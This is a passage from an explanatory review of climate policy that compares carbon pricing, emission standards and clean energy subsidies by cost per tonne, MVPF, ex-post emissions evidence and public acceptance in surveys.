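The standard costs almost as much as the benefit it brings, while the tax costs less than a third as much. But drivers lose about four times as much under the tax, and they come out ahead only if the government returns enough of the revenue to them. Hahn and colleagues calculate what would happen if the government adjusted income taxes until drivers and producers were exactly as well off as under the standard. The government would still have 78 cents left, whereas the standard costs it 14 cents, so the tax is better by 92 cents. Using the other two studies' estimates, the difference is 78 cents and $1.00.

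Much of this advantage comes from the accidents and congestion avoided when people drive less, which Hahn and colleagues name as the key reason the tax does better. The gap would be smaller for a government that cared only about CO2.

### Three meanings of cost per tonne

In 2018, the economists Kenneth Gillingham and James Stock gathered published estimates of what various policies cost per tonne of CO2 avoided. The cheapest was nudging people to save energy, using information or social pressure instead of money. Subsidies for home solar panels were among the most expensive. Hahn and colleagues point out that these two figures measure different things. The figure for the nudge is the value of the resources it uses minus the value of the energy it saves, while the figure for solar panels is what the government pays.

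Hahn and colleagues find three definitions of cost per tonne in the literature that economists often confuse. The resource cost covers the equipment, fuel and labour needed to avoid a tonne of CO2. The government cost is net public spending per tonne. The social cost is the government cost minus all benefits except lower CO2 emissions. The subtracted benefits include cleaner air and the money recipients gain.

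A policy's cost per tonne can change greatly depending on how cost is defined. Rebates for efficient appliances have a resource cost of −$2 a tonne, because the electricity saved is worth slightly more than the extra cost of the appliance. Their government cost is $474 a tonne, because most rebates go to people who would have bought the efficient model anyway. The wind subsidy in the earlier example cost the treasury far more per tonne than it cost society for the same reason. A ranking that uses government cost for subsidies and resource cost for other policies will make subsidies look worse than they are.

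The social cost has a problem too, because negative values are hard to compare. Suppose two policies each bring $100 of net benefits, not counting the climate benefit. One avoids 1 tonne and the other avoids 10, so their social costs are −$100 and −$10 a tonne. The second policy is clearly better, but its cost looks higher. In Hahn and colleagues' estimates, electric car subsidies have a social cost of −$415 a tonne and wind credits −$32, although wind credits do far more good per dollar.

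### Which power plants close first

*Carbon Pricing, Clean Electricity Standards, and Clean Electricity Subsidies* (Borenstein and Kellogg, 2022) compares three ways of replacing fossil power in the United States. A clean electricity standard requires a minimum share of power to come from sources that the law counts as clean. Unlike the tradable performance standard described earlier, it treats gas and coal the same. A clean power subsidy also treats them the same, so it closes plants in the same order as the clean electricity standard.

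Let c be the cost of keeping a fossil plant running, e its emissions in tonnes, and R the cost of clean power, all per MWh. The standard works like a charge t on every MWh of fossil power, so a plant closes when

c + t > R.

Under a carbon price of τ dollars a tonne, it closes when

c + τe > R.

Suppose clean power costs $64 per MWh, Borenstein and Kellogg's starting figure. For each MWh, a coal plant costs $35 to run and emits 1 tonne, while a gas plant costs $25 and emits 0.4 tonnes. As the standard tightens, the coal plant closes when the charge passes $29 per MWh, and the gas plant closes when it passes $39. A carbon price also closes the coal plant first, at $29 a tonne, and closes the gas plant at $97.50.

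If a higher gas price raises the gas plant's running cost to $45, the standard closes the gas plant before the coal plant, at a charge of $19. The carbon price still closes the coal plant first, at $29 a tonne, because the gas plant stays open until the carbon price reaches $47.50. The first MWh of clean power then avoids one tonne of CO2 under the carbon price but only 0.4 tonnes under the standard.

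The gap between the policies therefore depends on whether the plants that cost most to run also emit the most. If operating costs and emission rates were perfectly correlated, both policies would close plants in the same order.

Borenstein and Kellogg measured this correlation for 2,345 generating units, using 2019 data. They assumed that the most expensive 10% of fossil generation would stay open to keep the grid reliable. For the rest, the correlation was 0.88, since modern gas plants were cheaper and cleaner than coal plants. They then simulated closing these plants over 15 years and found that total emissions were only 2.2% higher under the standard than under a carbon price. Most of that difference came from plants that were still open, because a carbon price also shifts output from coal to gas before any plant closes.

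The small gap depends on cheap gas. In 2019 gas cost American generators $2.89 per million British thermal units, and the gap stays small up to about $3.50. At $6, the correlation falls to −0.62 and emissions are 41.4% higher under the standard. Borenstein and Kellogg doubt that $6 would last, because demand for gas would fall as plants closed. If it did last, they expect that coal prices would rise too, which would narrow the gap. However, Goulder and Hafstead assumed a gas price close to $6 in an earlier study and found that a clean electricity standard cost society much more than a carbon tax. Different assumptions about gas prices may help explain why economists have disagreed about clean electricity standards.

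The 2.2% is a difference in emissions at the same share of clean power, not a difference in cost. A slightly stricter standard could make up for it, so the extra cost is probably small too. Borenstein and Kellogg's model also leaves out grid bottlenecks, which can keep a dirty plant open because nothing else can supply the towns around it.

Once all fossil plants have closed, the carbon price and the standard have identical effects. Nobody pays the carbon price any more, and electricity costs the same under both. A subsidy has to continue, because clean power plants won't cover their costs without it.

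During the transition, the policies differ much more in who pays than in emissions. In the simulation with 2019 gas prices, a carbon price below $50 a tonne closes nearly all the coal plants, but a price above $100 is needed to close most of the gas plants. Under the carbon price, the government collects $391 billion over the 15 years, mostly at the expense of electricity customers. Under the standard, it collects nothing, and electricity in the early years is cheaper than with no policy. Borenstein and Kellogg cite work by Sallee showing that a government could hardly use the revenue to compensate every household, because households use very different amounts of power.

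### When electricity already costs too much

Borenstein and Kellogg's simulations assume that customers use the same amount of electricity whatever it costs, so they leave out the reduction in use when a carbon price makes electricity more expensive. But Fowlie's figures for California showed that American electricity can already be too expensive.

Households nationwide pay on average about $80 per MWh more than the wholesale cost of their power, largely because the price of each unit includes the cost of the grid. Borenstein and Bushnell, whose work Borenstein and Kellogg draw on, found that most households already pay more for an extra unit than it costs society, including the damage from pollution.

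Suppose an extra MWh costs $40 to supply and causes $50 of damage, for a full cost of $90. With an $80 markup on the supply cost, a family pays $120. If the family values that MWh at $130, perhaps because it would run a heat pump in place of a gas boiler, it buys the power and society gains $40. A carbon price that charged for all the damage would raise the price to $170, so the family would keep its gas boiler and the $40 gain would be lost. A clean power subsidy that lowered the price to $100 would encourage more families to switch, and they would still pay more than the full cost of their power.

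In such places, a standard or even a subsidy can be more efficient than a carbon price. A carbon price would regain its usual advantage if states reformed electricity rates, for example by charging for the grid through a fixed monthly fee.

The example also assumes that the carbon price covers electricity but not the gas that heats the house. A price on all fuels would make the boiler more expensive to run too, giving the family more reason to switch. For cars, American petrol usually sells for less than its full cost to society, so a petrol tax brings the price closer to that cost. A charge on electricity alone often moves the price of electricity further from its full cost. This difference helps explain why pricing performs so well in the studies of cars and less well in those of electricity.

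### What a dollar of public money buys

Hahn and colleagues don't rank policies mainly by cost per tonne. They use the marginal value of public funds (MVPF), which is

MVPF = benefits to everyone affected ÷ net cost to the government.

The benefits include the money recipients get, cleaner air, lower prices for later buyers and less climate damage worldwide. A subsidy with an MVPF of 3 brings $3 of benefits for each dollar it costs the government. For a tax, the MVPF is what people lose for each dollar raised, so a lower figure is better.

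Adding $1 to the wind production credit, for example, gives wind companies $1. If they build as much more in response as one study estimates, it also brings $3.45 of environmental benefits. Wind turbines get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience, which is worth another $1.46 to future buyers and the climate. The benefits total about $5.90. The government spends more than the extra dollar because the additional wind farms also claim the existing credit. Its net cost is $1.28, and dividing the benefits by this cost gives an MVPF of 4.6. The average MVPF across three US studies is 5.87.

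Electric car subsidies do much less. Most buyers would have bought an electric car anyway, so the government spends roughly $30,000 for each additional car sold. That gives a government cost of $1,356 a tonne, one of the highest of all the policies, but the average MVPF is still 1.45. The two measures differ because a dollar paid to someone who would have bought the car anyway counts in the MVPF as both a dollar of benefit and a dollar of cost, which pulls the MVPF towards 1.

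| Subsidy | MVPF with learning | MVPF without learning |
|---|---|---|
| Wind production credits | 5.87 | 3.85 |
| Home solar panels | 3.86 | 1.45 |
| Electric cars | 1.45 | 0.96 |

Petrol taxes have an average MVPF of 0.67, so people lose only 67 cents for each dollar the government raises, compared with between $1 and $2 for income taxes. Cap-and-trade did even better in the cases Hahn and colleagues studied, which include systems in California and the north-eastern states. Selling fewer allowances raised revenue and still left people better off overall, because the environmental benefits were worth more than the higher allowance prices cost. The MVPF was therefore below zero. Hahn and colleagues warn that closing coal plants may have been an unusually easy way to cut emissions, so later cuts may not do as well.

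These results support both carbon pricing and some subsidies. If a government raised $1 from a petrol tax and spent it on wind credits, people would gain $5.87 from the credits and lose $0.67 from the tax, a net gain of $5.20. This assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a driver, a wind company and someone born in 2060, which a government may not accept.

The MVPF is less useful for evaluating standards because they cost the government little or nothing. For renewable energy requirements, as for fuel economy standards, Hahn and colleagues asked whether taxes and subsidies could achieve the same result for less. They found that combining wind credits with income tax changes did better than state renewable energy requirements, although economists usually rank mandates above subsidies.

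The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, commissioned two reviews of the paper. Emmerling (2025), in *Evaluation 1*, called it excellent and thought it offered insights that cost-per-tonne figures often miss. Venmans (2025), in *Evaluation 2*, stressed that it ranks policies within a given government budget. The paper scored 90.5 out of 100, compared with an average of 75.5, and had the best combined score of the 45 papers in Reinstein's *Exceptional Research from The Unjournal* (2025). Despite these ratings, its results depend on uncertain estimates of learning and of how much companies build in response to a subsidy.

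### What would settle the argument over subsidies

Without learning, the electric car subsidy brings slightly less than a dollar of benefits for each dollar it costs. Hahn and colleagues took their learning rates from the long fall in prices as production grew. Battery costs fell 0.42% for each 1% increase in total past production, or about 25% per doubling. Barwick and colleagues separated out other causes of falling costs and estimated a fall of only 9.2% per doubling. At that rate, the learning benefit would be much smaller and the MVPF for electric cars would probably be close to 1.

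Hahn and colleagues also assume that all the benefits of learning go to the industry as a whole, which they acknowledge is optimistic. If a battery maker keeps some of what it learns to itself, it already has a reason to produce more, so the case for a subsidy is weaker.

Wind credits pass the test even without learning, but their value depends on how many more turbines companies build in response. The American estimates of this response come from years when turbines cost much more. Hahn and colleagues assume that a 1% fall in the cost of wind power still increases building by the same percentage. Under this assumption, a dollar of subsidy has a bigger effect than before because it covers a larger share of a turbine's cost. If a dollar instead has the same effect as before, the MVPF falls from 5.87 to 2.86. With estimates from European subsidies, the MVPF ranges from 1.50 to 9.15.

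*Costs Come First in a Reset Climate Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that industrial policy for mature technologies is expensive and often reduces welfare. Wind power is a mature technology, so this claim conflicts with Hahn and colleagues' ranking. The federation's view would be right for wind farms in states with binding renewable energy requirements, where Bistline and Watten expect federal credits to add nothing, but it is harder to defend where the credits still lead companies to build.

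The value of wind credits also depends on whose benefits count. Counting only benefits to the United States lowers the MVPF of wind credits to 1.89 and that of home solar subsidies to 1.18. Wind credits are still worthwhile on this basis, but much of the case for them depends on benefits to other countries.

Avoiding a carbon price is therefore expensive for cars, because standards do little to reduce driving. It costs little in American electricity while natural gas is cheap, and may save money where households already pay too much for power. For subsidies to new technologies, economists still most need to measure how much one company's production lowers its rivals' costs. Falling prices alone can't show this, because research, larger factories and cheaper materials also lowered costs over the same years. Economists would need a case where a subsidy suddenly raised production at some companies,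 and cost records from competitors that didn't receive it.

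## How far has each instrument cut emissions?

Much of the evidence on cost comes from simulations of how firms and drivers would respond to a policy. Ex-post evaluations instead estimate a policy's effect by comparing emissions after it began with what they would have been without it. Researchers have done dozens of these evaluations for carbon prices but far fewer for standards, so they can't yet rank the instruments by how much they have cut emissions. Even on carbon prices, people who have read many of the same studies disagree about the results.

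Nobody can observe what a country would have emitted without its policy, so researchers usually estimate it with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose emissions from power plants fall by 15% over five years in states that price carbon and by 5% in similar states that don't. A researcher would credit the price with the extra 10 percentage points, assuming that emissions in both groups would have changed by the same percentage without the price. That assumption fails if the states with a price also subsidised wind power, or if they had more old coal plants that were about to close anyway.

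### Carbon prices

The largest review of these studies is by Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations on the effectiveness of carbon pricing*. They screened 16,748 articles and kept 80 that tried to isolate the effect of a carbon tax or trading system on emissions. These gave 483 estimates for 21 schemes. The reviewers converted every estimate to the percentage gap between actual emissions and those expected without the carbon price. They assumed that the gap opens when the price starts and then stays the same.

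On average, a carbon price lowered emissions by 10.4%. At least 17 of the 21 schemes had a statistically significant effect, cutting emissions by 5% to 21%. These figures are probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. To correct for this, Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues recalculated the results using only the most precise estimates, about 30% of the total. The average fell to 6.8% and the range to between 4% and 15%. They also judged 46% of the studies to have a medium or high risk of bias, for example because of a badly chosen comparison group, but excluding those studies hardly changed the average.

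The size of the cut had little to do with the size of the price.

| Scheme | Average price per tonne (2010 dollars) | Estimated cut, all studies |
|---|---|---|
| Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), north-eastern US | $3 | 21% |
| Eight Chinese pilot trading systems | Below or about $8 | 13.1% |
| EU trading system | $20 | 7.3% |
| British Columbia carbon tax | $18 | 5.4% |

Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues don't conclude that low prices work better than high ones. Cutting emissions was cheaper in China than in Europe or Canada, and Chinese companies faced fewer other charges on energy. Companies may also have taken even a low price as a sign that the government was serious about climate policy. Within a single scheme, raising the price should still cut emissions further, but the review couldn't test this well because prices in most of these schemes were fairly steady during the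 years studied. Only nine of the primary studies estimated how emissions respond to changes in a carbon price.

The evidence also leaves out most of the world's carbon prices. The reviewers found studies of only 20 of the 73 in force in 2023, plus one study of the tax that Australia repealed after two years. Fewer than ten studies covered schemes with an average price above $30.

### Ten per cent once, or one per cent a year?

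Three years earlier, Green (2021) reviewed 37 studies in *Does carbon pricing reduce emissions?* and found that carbon pricing generally cuts emissions by between 0% and 2% a year, and that the EU system cuts them by no more than 1.5% a year. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues call their own figures substantially larger and criticise Green for having no clear method of combining the studies. But the two sets of figures can't be compared directly, because theirs measure how far emissions are below the level expected without carbon pricing, while hers are annual rates of reduction.

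Suppose a country would emit 100 million tonnes a year without a carbon price, and the price immediately lowers this to 90 million and keeps it there. The country then avoids 10 million tonnes, or 10%, every year. Dividing that 10% by the number of years the policy has run gives 1% a year after ten years and 0.5% a year after 20, so the policy looks weaker the longer it lasts, even though it avoids the same amount each year.

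An annual rate can also describe a gradual fall. If the price lowers emissions to 99 million tonnes in the first year, 98 million in the second and eventually 90 million in the tenth, that is 1% a year over the decade. But the country avoids only 55 million tonnes in total, compared with 100 million if emissions fall to 90 million in the first year and stay there.

How large the cut from British Columbia's carbon tax appears depends heavily on the measure used. Green cites a review that put it at between 5% and 15% over about seven years, which she converts to a little under 2% a year at most. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues estimate a cut of 5.4%, near the bottom of that range. Green's review is the more pessimistic of the two, but the source it cites for this tax is the more favourable one.

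The studies also differ in which emissions they count. Green cites one that found the EU system cut the EU's total emissions by 3.8% between 2008 and 2016, or about 0.5% a year. But the system covers less than half of those emissions, so if the whole cut came from the companies it covers, their emissions fell by more than 8%.

Green's argument is stronger when she compares these cuts with what climate targets require. Global emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2010 and 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C, and a one-off cut of 7% or 10% is a small part of that. She adds that most of the cuts came from switching fuels and using energy more efficiently, which won't by themselves bring emissions to zero. Whether the effect of a carbon price grows over time therefore matters a great deal. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found larger cuts in studies that covered more years, but they are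 cautious about this result because most of those studies assumed a constant effect.

### How much can the studies detect?

MCC, the research institute that led the 2024 review, announced it in a press release, *Carbon pricing works* (2024). MCC's director, Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-wrote the review, said facts could resolve the "conflict of beliefs" over the main instrument of climate policy. In April 2026, Piseddu, Brodeur and colleagues argued in *The Power of Carbon Pricing* that the evidence was too weak to resolve it.

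Their main concern is statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect. Suppose a carbon price cuts emissions by 3%, but changes in weather, fuel prices and the economy typically throw a study's estimate off by about 5 percentage points. By the usual test, an estimated cut is statistically significant only if it is about 10% or more. Fewer than one study in ten would produce an estimate that large, and those that did would overstate the true effect more than threefold. If journals publish mainly those studies, readers will think the carbon price reduced emissions by about 10% or more.

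Low carbon prices make this problem worse because they have small effects. The median price in the review was only $12 a tonne, though three schemes with prices above $100 raised the mean to $26. Piseddu and colleagues therefore doubt the review's working assumption that the true effect was 10.4%, which it used to decide which studies were precise enough. On that assumption, 34% of the estimates have adequate power, but only 14% do if the true effect was half as large.

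Research on fuel prices gives a rough check on the assumption. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues cite reviews finding that a 1% rise in the price of fuel cuts its use by 0.31% to 0.85% in the long run. A carbon price of $10 a tonne adds about 2% to the cost of petrol, so it should cut petrol use by less than 2%. The effect on coal power could plausibly be larger, because the same $10 would raise the running costs of the coal plant in the earlier examples from $35 to $45 per MWh, which could be enough for a gas plant to replace it. Piseddu and colleagues are probably right that 10.4% is too high for many schemes, but a low price can still matter where companies have a close substitute for coal.

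In its main results, the 2024 review applied its checks for bias and low power separately. Piseddu and colleagues applied both together, and the number of schemes with a significant cut fell from 17 to 13. They then judged each estimate's power against the average effect for its own scheme, rather than against 10.4% for every scheme. Only 91 of the 483 estimates passed both checks, and nine schemes still had a significant cut. Eight of these are the Chinese pilots, which the 2024 review had combined into a single estimate, and the ninth is RGGI.

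RGGI began at about the same time as the shale gas boom, which made it cheaper for power companies to switch from coal to gas. Some generation also moved to neighbouring states. Green cites a study in which RGGI lowered emissions by 8.8 million tonnes a year in its member states but raised them by 4.5 million in surrounding states, which cancelled about half of the cut. A researcher who used those neighbours as the comparison group would overstate RGGI's effect even more, because the rise in their emissions would widen the gap between them and the member states.

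However, a scheme with a modest effect will find it hard to pass the strictest test. A study has adequate power only if the true effect is at least about 2.8 times its standard error, a measure of how far its estimate is likely to be off. RGGI's average estimated cut is 21%, so a standard error of 7.5 percentage points is small enough. British Columbia's is 5.4%, so the standard error has to be below 2 points, and the tax could fail the test even if it really did cut emissions by 5%.

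Piseddu and colleagues point out that the same noise also prevents researchers from concluding that carbon pricing fails, and they cite Green's review as an example of that conclusion. A study that can't reliably detect a 5% cut in emissions also can't show that there was no cut.

Combining many imprecise studies can reveal an average effect that none of them could establish alone, as long as the missing studies aren't mainly those that found no effect. That condition doesn't fully hold here, since Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found signs of selective publication. Most likely, carbon prices have usually cut emissions by several per cent. That average is better supported than most of the figures for individual schemes, and 6.8% is more believable than 10.4%, though it may still be too high.

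### Searching for sudden falls in emissions

One of the largest emissions cuts credited to a carbon price is in Britain, which from 2013 charged power companies a fee on top of the EU allowance price. Green cites a study that found this fee lowered power-sector emissions by 41% to 49% in four years. But Britain was also subsidising renewable power, tightening air pollution limits and planning to close its coal plants. When researchers set out to evaluate one policy, they can easily credit it with cuts that other policies caused.

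Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, first searched for large, sudden falls in emissions and then looked for policies that might explain them. The policies came from an OECD database of about 1,500 that 41 countries adopted or tightened between 1998 and 2022. For each country, they modelled emissions from buildings, electricity, industry and transport, using economic output, population, weather and existing trends. An algorithm then looked for dates when a country's emissions dropped well below the model's prediction, compared with other countries at a similar stage of development.

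They found 69 such breaks, with an average fall in emissions of 19.4%. In 63 of them, the country had adopted or tightened at least one relevant policy at around the same time. In 70% of those 63, it had adopted or tightened two or more policies.

| Sector | Breaks found | Average fall in emissions | Share of matched breaks with more than one policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 24 | 22.7% | 60% |
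| Transport | 19 | 12.6% | 94% |
| Industry | 16 | 18.4% | 54% |
| Electricity | 10 | 26% | 67% |

Most policies had larger effects in combination than alone. In buildings, for example, emissions fell by about 32% where bans and phase-outs of fossil fuel heating were part of a mix, but only about 13% where they were used alone. Taxes were the exception, with effects that were about as large or larger when used alone. The tax category includes ordinary fuel taxes as well as carbon taxes and emissions trading, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of carbon pricing.

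Stechemesser and colleagues think pricing often makes the other policies in a mix effective. For example, a fuel tax can offset the rebound in driving from a standard for new cars, and it also affects owners of older cars. This is a good explanation, but their method can't show which policy in a mix cut emissions, or whether one of them made the others less effective.

The best combination also depended on the sector and the country. In rich countries, pricing alone accounted for 43% of the successful cases in industry, where companies watch their costs closely. In transport, a third of the successes combined pricing with subsidies. In the electricity sector of developing countries, Stechemesser and colleagues found no success with pricing at all, although about 13% of the policies adopted there were pricing policies. The OECD, which took part in the study, says this is partly because prices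 were too low. The researchers also suspect that prices have less effect where governments control the electricity market. However, there were only ten electricity breaks worldwide, so these patterns depend on very few cases.

### What the search can miss

More than 69 of the 1,500 policies may have worked, because the method could detect only falls in emissions above a minimum that ranged from 4.5% to 13%. The average effect of a carbon price, 6.8% after correction for publication bias, would often be too small to detect. The method also controlled for EU-wide policies, so it would miss most of the effect that the EU trading system had on all member states together.

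The effects of gradual policies are especially easy to miss because they don't cause a sudden break in emissions. If a standard makes new cars 30% cleaner and drivers replace one-fifteenth of all cars each year, emissions fall by about 2% a year and are 30% lower after 15 years. The effect of a slowly rising carbon tax is easy to miss for the same reason.

Matching policies to breaks is weaker evidence than it appears. The database averages about nine policies for each country and sector over 25 years, or roughly one every three years, so some would fall close to a date chosen at random. A match therefore shows only that a policy could have caused the fall in emissions. A stronger case needs evidence of how it did so, such as records of which plants closed and why.

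### Standards and whole sets of policies

Standards are widely used but, as Stechemesser and colleagues point out, they are the least studied of the main instruments. Their own search provides some of the best evidence. In rich countries, regulation without pricing or subsidies accounted for a third of the successful cases in electricity and 27% in buildings. In developing countries, it accounted for a third of those in transport. Large cuts can therefore follow regulation without a carbon price, though "regulation" here includes bans and building codes as well as emission standards. The large cut in US transport emissions came when the government combined CO2 standards for vehicles with tax incentives and subsidies for cleaner ones, so it can't be credited to the standards alone.

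California has both a carbon price, set through cap-and-trade, and a renewable energy requirement. Green quotes a report on the state's electricity emissions from its Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises lawmakers. The office reported a general view that cap-and-trade had done relatively little to reduce these emissions compared with policies such as the renewable energy requirement. It based this on conversations with researchers and others involved in the policy, because it found no scholarly studies of the question.

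*Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions* (Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues, 2026) compares countries' whole sets of climate policies instead of looking for breaks in emissions. It covers 3,917 policies in 43 countries from 2000 to 2022, and estimates that without them, CO2 emissions in 2022 would have been 3.1 billion tonnes higher. Economic instruments had stronger effects than regulations, but they included feed-in tariffs and subsidies for electric cars, so the result doesn't show that carbon prices work better than subsidies.

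They also found that emissions per unit of economic output fell faster in countries that concentrated on one type of policy. Estonia relied mostly on economic instruments and Israel mostly on regulation, and both had relatively large reductions. This seems to conflict with Stechemesser and colleagues' finding that combinations work best, but both could be true, because a country that relies mainly on economic instruments can still combine a tax and a subsidy in one sector. These are correlations, however, and a government that is good at carrying out policy may simply be more likely to specialise.

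### The Inflation Reduction Act so far

Researchers have had little time to evaluate the IRA, because Congress cut back its tax credits through the OBBBA in July 2025, three years after passing it. Investment in clean energy rose sharply during those years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress's "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shrink Renewable Energy Investments* (2025). The research firm Rhodium Group reported that clean technology factories tied to nearly $150 billion of investment were operating in the United States by the time the OBBBA passed.

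Neither fact shows how much the IRA cut emissions. Companies would have built some of these projects even without the credits. A solar panel factory also doesn't avoid any CO2 until its panels replace fossil power. Balkir's study of energy communities comes closer to an evaluation, but it measured renewable capacity, not emissions.

The larger claims about the IRA come from models. *Impacts of the Inflation Reduction Act and One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (Bistline, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed these projections, which showed US emissions falling roughly twice as much by 2035 with the law than without it. The models also projected that investment in clean electricity would roughly double over the decade, and that each household would save between $68 and $430 a year on energy by 2035.

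The forecast doubling can't be fairly compared with the far smaller effects measured for typical carbon prices. The IRA figure is a forecast for a large package of subsidies meant to run for a decade or more, while the carbon price figures describe what mostly low prices did in their early years. The forecast also depends on how much of the subsidised investment would have happened anyway. Nobody will be able to check it against the outcome in 2035, because the OBBBA changed the law. Researchers can still evaluate the three years in which the full credits applied, for instance by comparing projects that narrowly qualified for a credit with similar ones that didn't.

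### What would settle the comparison

The most useful new evidence on carbon pricing would come from periods of higher prices. EU allowances averaged about $20 in the years the reviewed studies cover and cost $85 in April 2026, more than twice as much even after inflation. If covered companies' emissions fell much faster as the price rose, relative to those of similar companies outside the system, that would suggest earlier studies found small effects because prices were low. If they did not fall faster, the critics' case would be much stronger.

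Canada ended its consumer fuel charge in April 2025, so researchers can test what happens when a carbon price is removed. Quebec can serve as a comparison because its own trading system still covers transport fuel. If the charge was cutting emissions, fuel use should rise in the provinces that lost it, relative to Quebec. The effect may be small, so researchers should work out in advance how much data they would need to detect it, and publish the result even if they find no effect.

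Standards and subsidies should be evaluated in the same way as carbon prices. US states introduced renewable energy requirements at different times and with different targets, so researchers can compare states to estimate the effects. To compare these policies with carbon prices, researchers would have to measure each one's effect in tonnes of CO2 over the same number of years, and include any emissions that moved to neighbouring states.

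Even that might not satisfy both sides. Kaufman (2026) observes in *What economists just don't get about climate change* that economists tend to ask which policy cuts the next tonne most cheaply, while most advocates of climate policy want changes that put the whole economy on a path to zero emissions. Those changes may take decades and happen mostly in other countries. Germany's subsidies, for example, made solar panels cheaper for everyone. A study comparing Germany's emissions with its neighbours' would miss the panels installed elsewhere, and if the neighbours bought some of them, it would make the German policy look less effective than it was.

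## Which instruments do voters accept?

Elected governments have to consider what an instrument costs, how far it cuts emissions, and whether it will lose them the next election. Researchers use surveys to record what people say about a policy, election studies to look for its effect on votes, and a third kind of study to find out whom people credit or blame for it. The results can differ even for one person. A voter in Michigan might tell a pollster that she likes subsidies for battery factories, credit her governor for the factory near her home, and vote against the president's party because of inflation.

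### Standards first, consumer taxes last

Jiang, Lauletta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Support for Inefficient Environmental Policy Instruments*, surveyed 1,817 American adults in the spring of 2023. They described four policies that would each cut power plants' greenhouse gas emissions by 20% by 2026: a tax on power plants' emissions, a tax on consumers' electricity that reflects its emissions, a cap-and-trade system and an emission standard. The cut was the same for every policy, whereas in most polls, people who prefer standards may simply think that standards cut emissions more.

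About half of the respondents ranked the standard first, and 80% ranked it first or second. Only 6% put the consumer tax first. But when Jiang and colleagues asked about each policy separately, none reached 40% support. Support was 27% for the tax on power plants and 14% for the consumer tax, and about as many people opposed the standard as supported it. Asking people only to choose between policies will therefore make standards look more popular than they are.

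Respondents could also choose how far each policy should cut emissions. On average they wanted a cut of 13% under a standard, slightly less under cap-and-trade or a tax on power plants, and only 1% to 2% under a consumer tax. By this measure, people accept carbon pricing almost as readily as a standard when the cost appears to fall on someone else.

Support for climate policy varied widely with political views. Only 15% of conservatives supported standards, the most popular policy, while nearly 20% of liberals supported even the consumer tax. Yet every demographic group ranked standards highest and consumer taxes lowest.

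The preference also appears outside the United States. Jiang and colleagues cite the economist Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, who surveyed more than 40,000 people in 20 countries. Compulsory, subsidised insulation and bans on polluting cars were more popular than taxes on flights or fossil fuels. Support depended mainly on whether people thought a policy would cut emissions, whether it would hurt poorer households, and whether they would lose money themselves. Explaining how policies work and who gains from them raised support in many countries, but describing the damage from climate change did not.

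### What a three-minute video changed

In the American survey, 70% of people said electricity bills had influenced their ranking, and only about 11% mentioned government revenue. Respondents expected the consumer tax to raise bills most and the standard to raise them less than either tax. Environmental economists who answered the same questions expected standards to raise bills more than market-based instruments would.

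Economists also tend to think it makes little difference whether the seller or the buyer hands over a tax. Suppose electricity costs $60 per MWh to supply and the government adds a tax of $20. Customers spend $80 whether the power company pays the tax and raises its price to $80, or they pay $60 to the company and $20 to the government. Jiang and colleagues showed a quarter of the respondents a three-minute video explaining this with the example of petrol.

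The tax on power plants was 13 percentage points more popular than the consumer tax among people who hadn't seen the video, but only 2 points more popular among those who had. Jiang and colleagues report that the video raised support for the consumer tax by 5 points, but lowered support for the tax on power plants by 6 and for standards by 7. Viewers seem to have realised that companies pass on the costs of those policies too.

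Another quarter watched a video explaining why a price cuts emissions more cheaply than a standard, as in the earlier example of firms A and B. It had little effect on their preference for standards over pricing. Only 13% of viewers could summarise it well, compared with 55% for the other video. It had more effect among college graduates, and in a parallel survey of a younger, more educated online sample it narrowed the gap in support from 14 points to 3. The main sample excluded the 29% of people who twice failed to match the policies to their definitions, so the public as a whole would probably have learned less.

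Respondents may have been right about how standards affect bills. As the coal plant example showed, a standard can raise power prices far less than a carbon tax. Standards cost society more, but the survey asked about household bills, and someone who doubts that the government will return the revenue has good reason to fear the tax. Jiang and colleagues accept that respondents may be right if they were thinking of bills with the tax included.

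The belief that a consumer tax costs households more than a tax on power plants is harder to defend, although a third of the economists held it. Some of them suggested that state regulators might stop utilities from passing a tax on to customers.

Some people may oppose carbon pricing for reasons unrelated to their bills. *Does paying to pollute make pollution seem less bad?* discusses the old objection that charging for pollution makes it an ordinary business expense and weakens its stigma. Someone who thinks companies shouldn't be able to buy the right to pollute won't change their mind on learning that emissions trading is cheaper.

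### Does returning the money help?

Many economists propose making a carbon tax acceptable by returning the revenue to households. France is a hard test of this idea, because its government had just abandoned planned carbon tax increases after the "yellow vest" protests. In *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, Douenne and Fabre (2022) asked a representative sample about a carbon tax with the revenue divided equally among all adults. According to Douenne, 70% of households would gain financially from this policy, but only 10% would support it.

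Most respondents thought they would lose money. They also tended to believe, wrongly, that the policy would hit the poor hardest, and they doubted that it would help the environment. In an earlier version of the study, Douenne and Fabre estimated that correcting all three beliefs would produce majority approval. But the information they gave people changed few minds, and opponents of the tax tended to dismiss good news about it. If people first decide that they dislike a tax and then look for reasons, explaining it better won't help much. The survey may exaggerate the problem, since it took place soon after mass protests against fuel taxes.

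Canada and Switzerland have both paid carbon rebates. Matto Mildenberger, one of the critics of carbon pricing discussed earlier, studied both countries with three colleagues in *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing* (2022). They surveyed a panel of Canadians five times before, during and after the introduction of the national carbon charge in 2019. They also surveyed Swiss residents. In both countries, many people didn't know about the rebate or underestimated it. When the researchers told people how much they received, support rose modestly in Switzerland but may have fallen in Canada, especially among Conservative voters. People's views of the rebate depended more on their party than on whether they gained.

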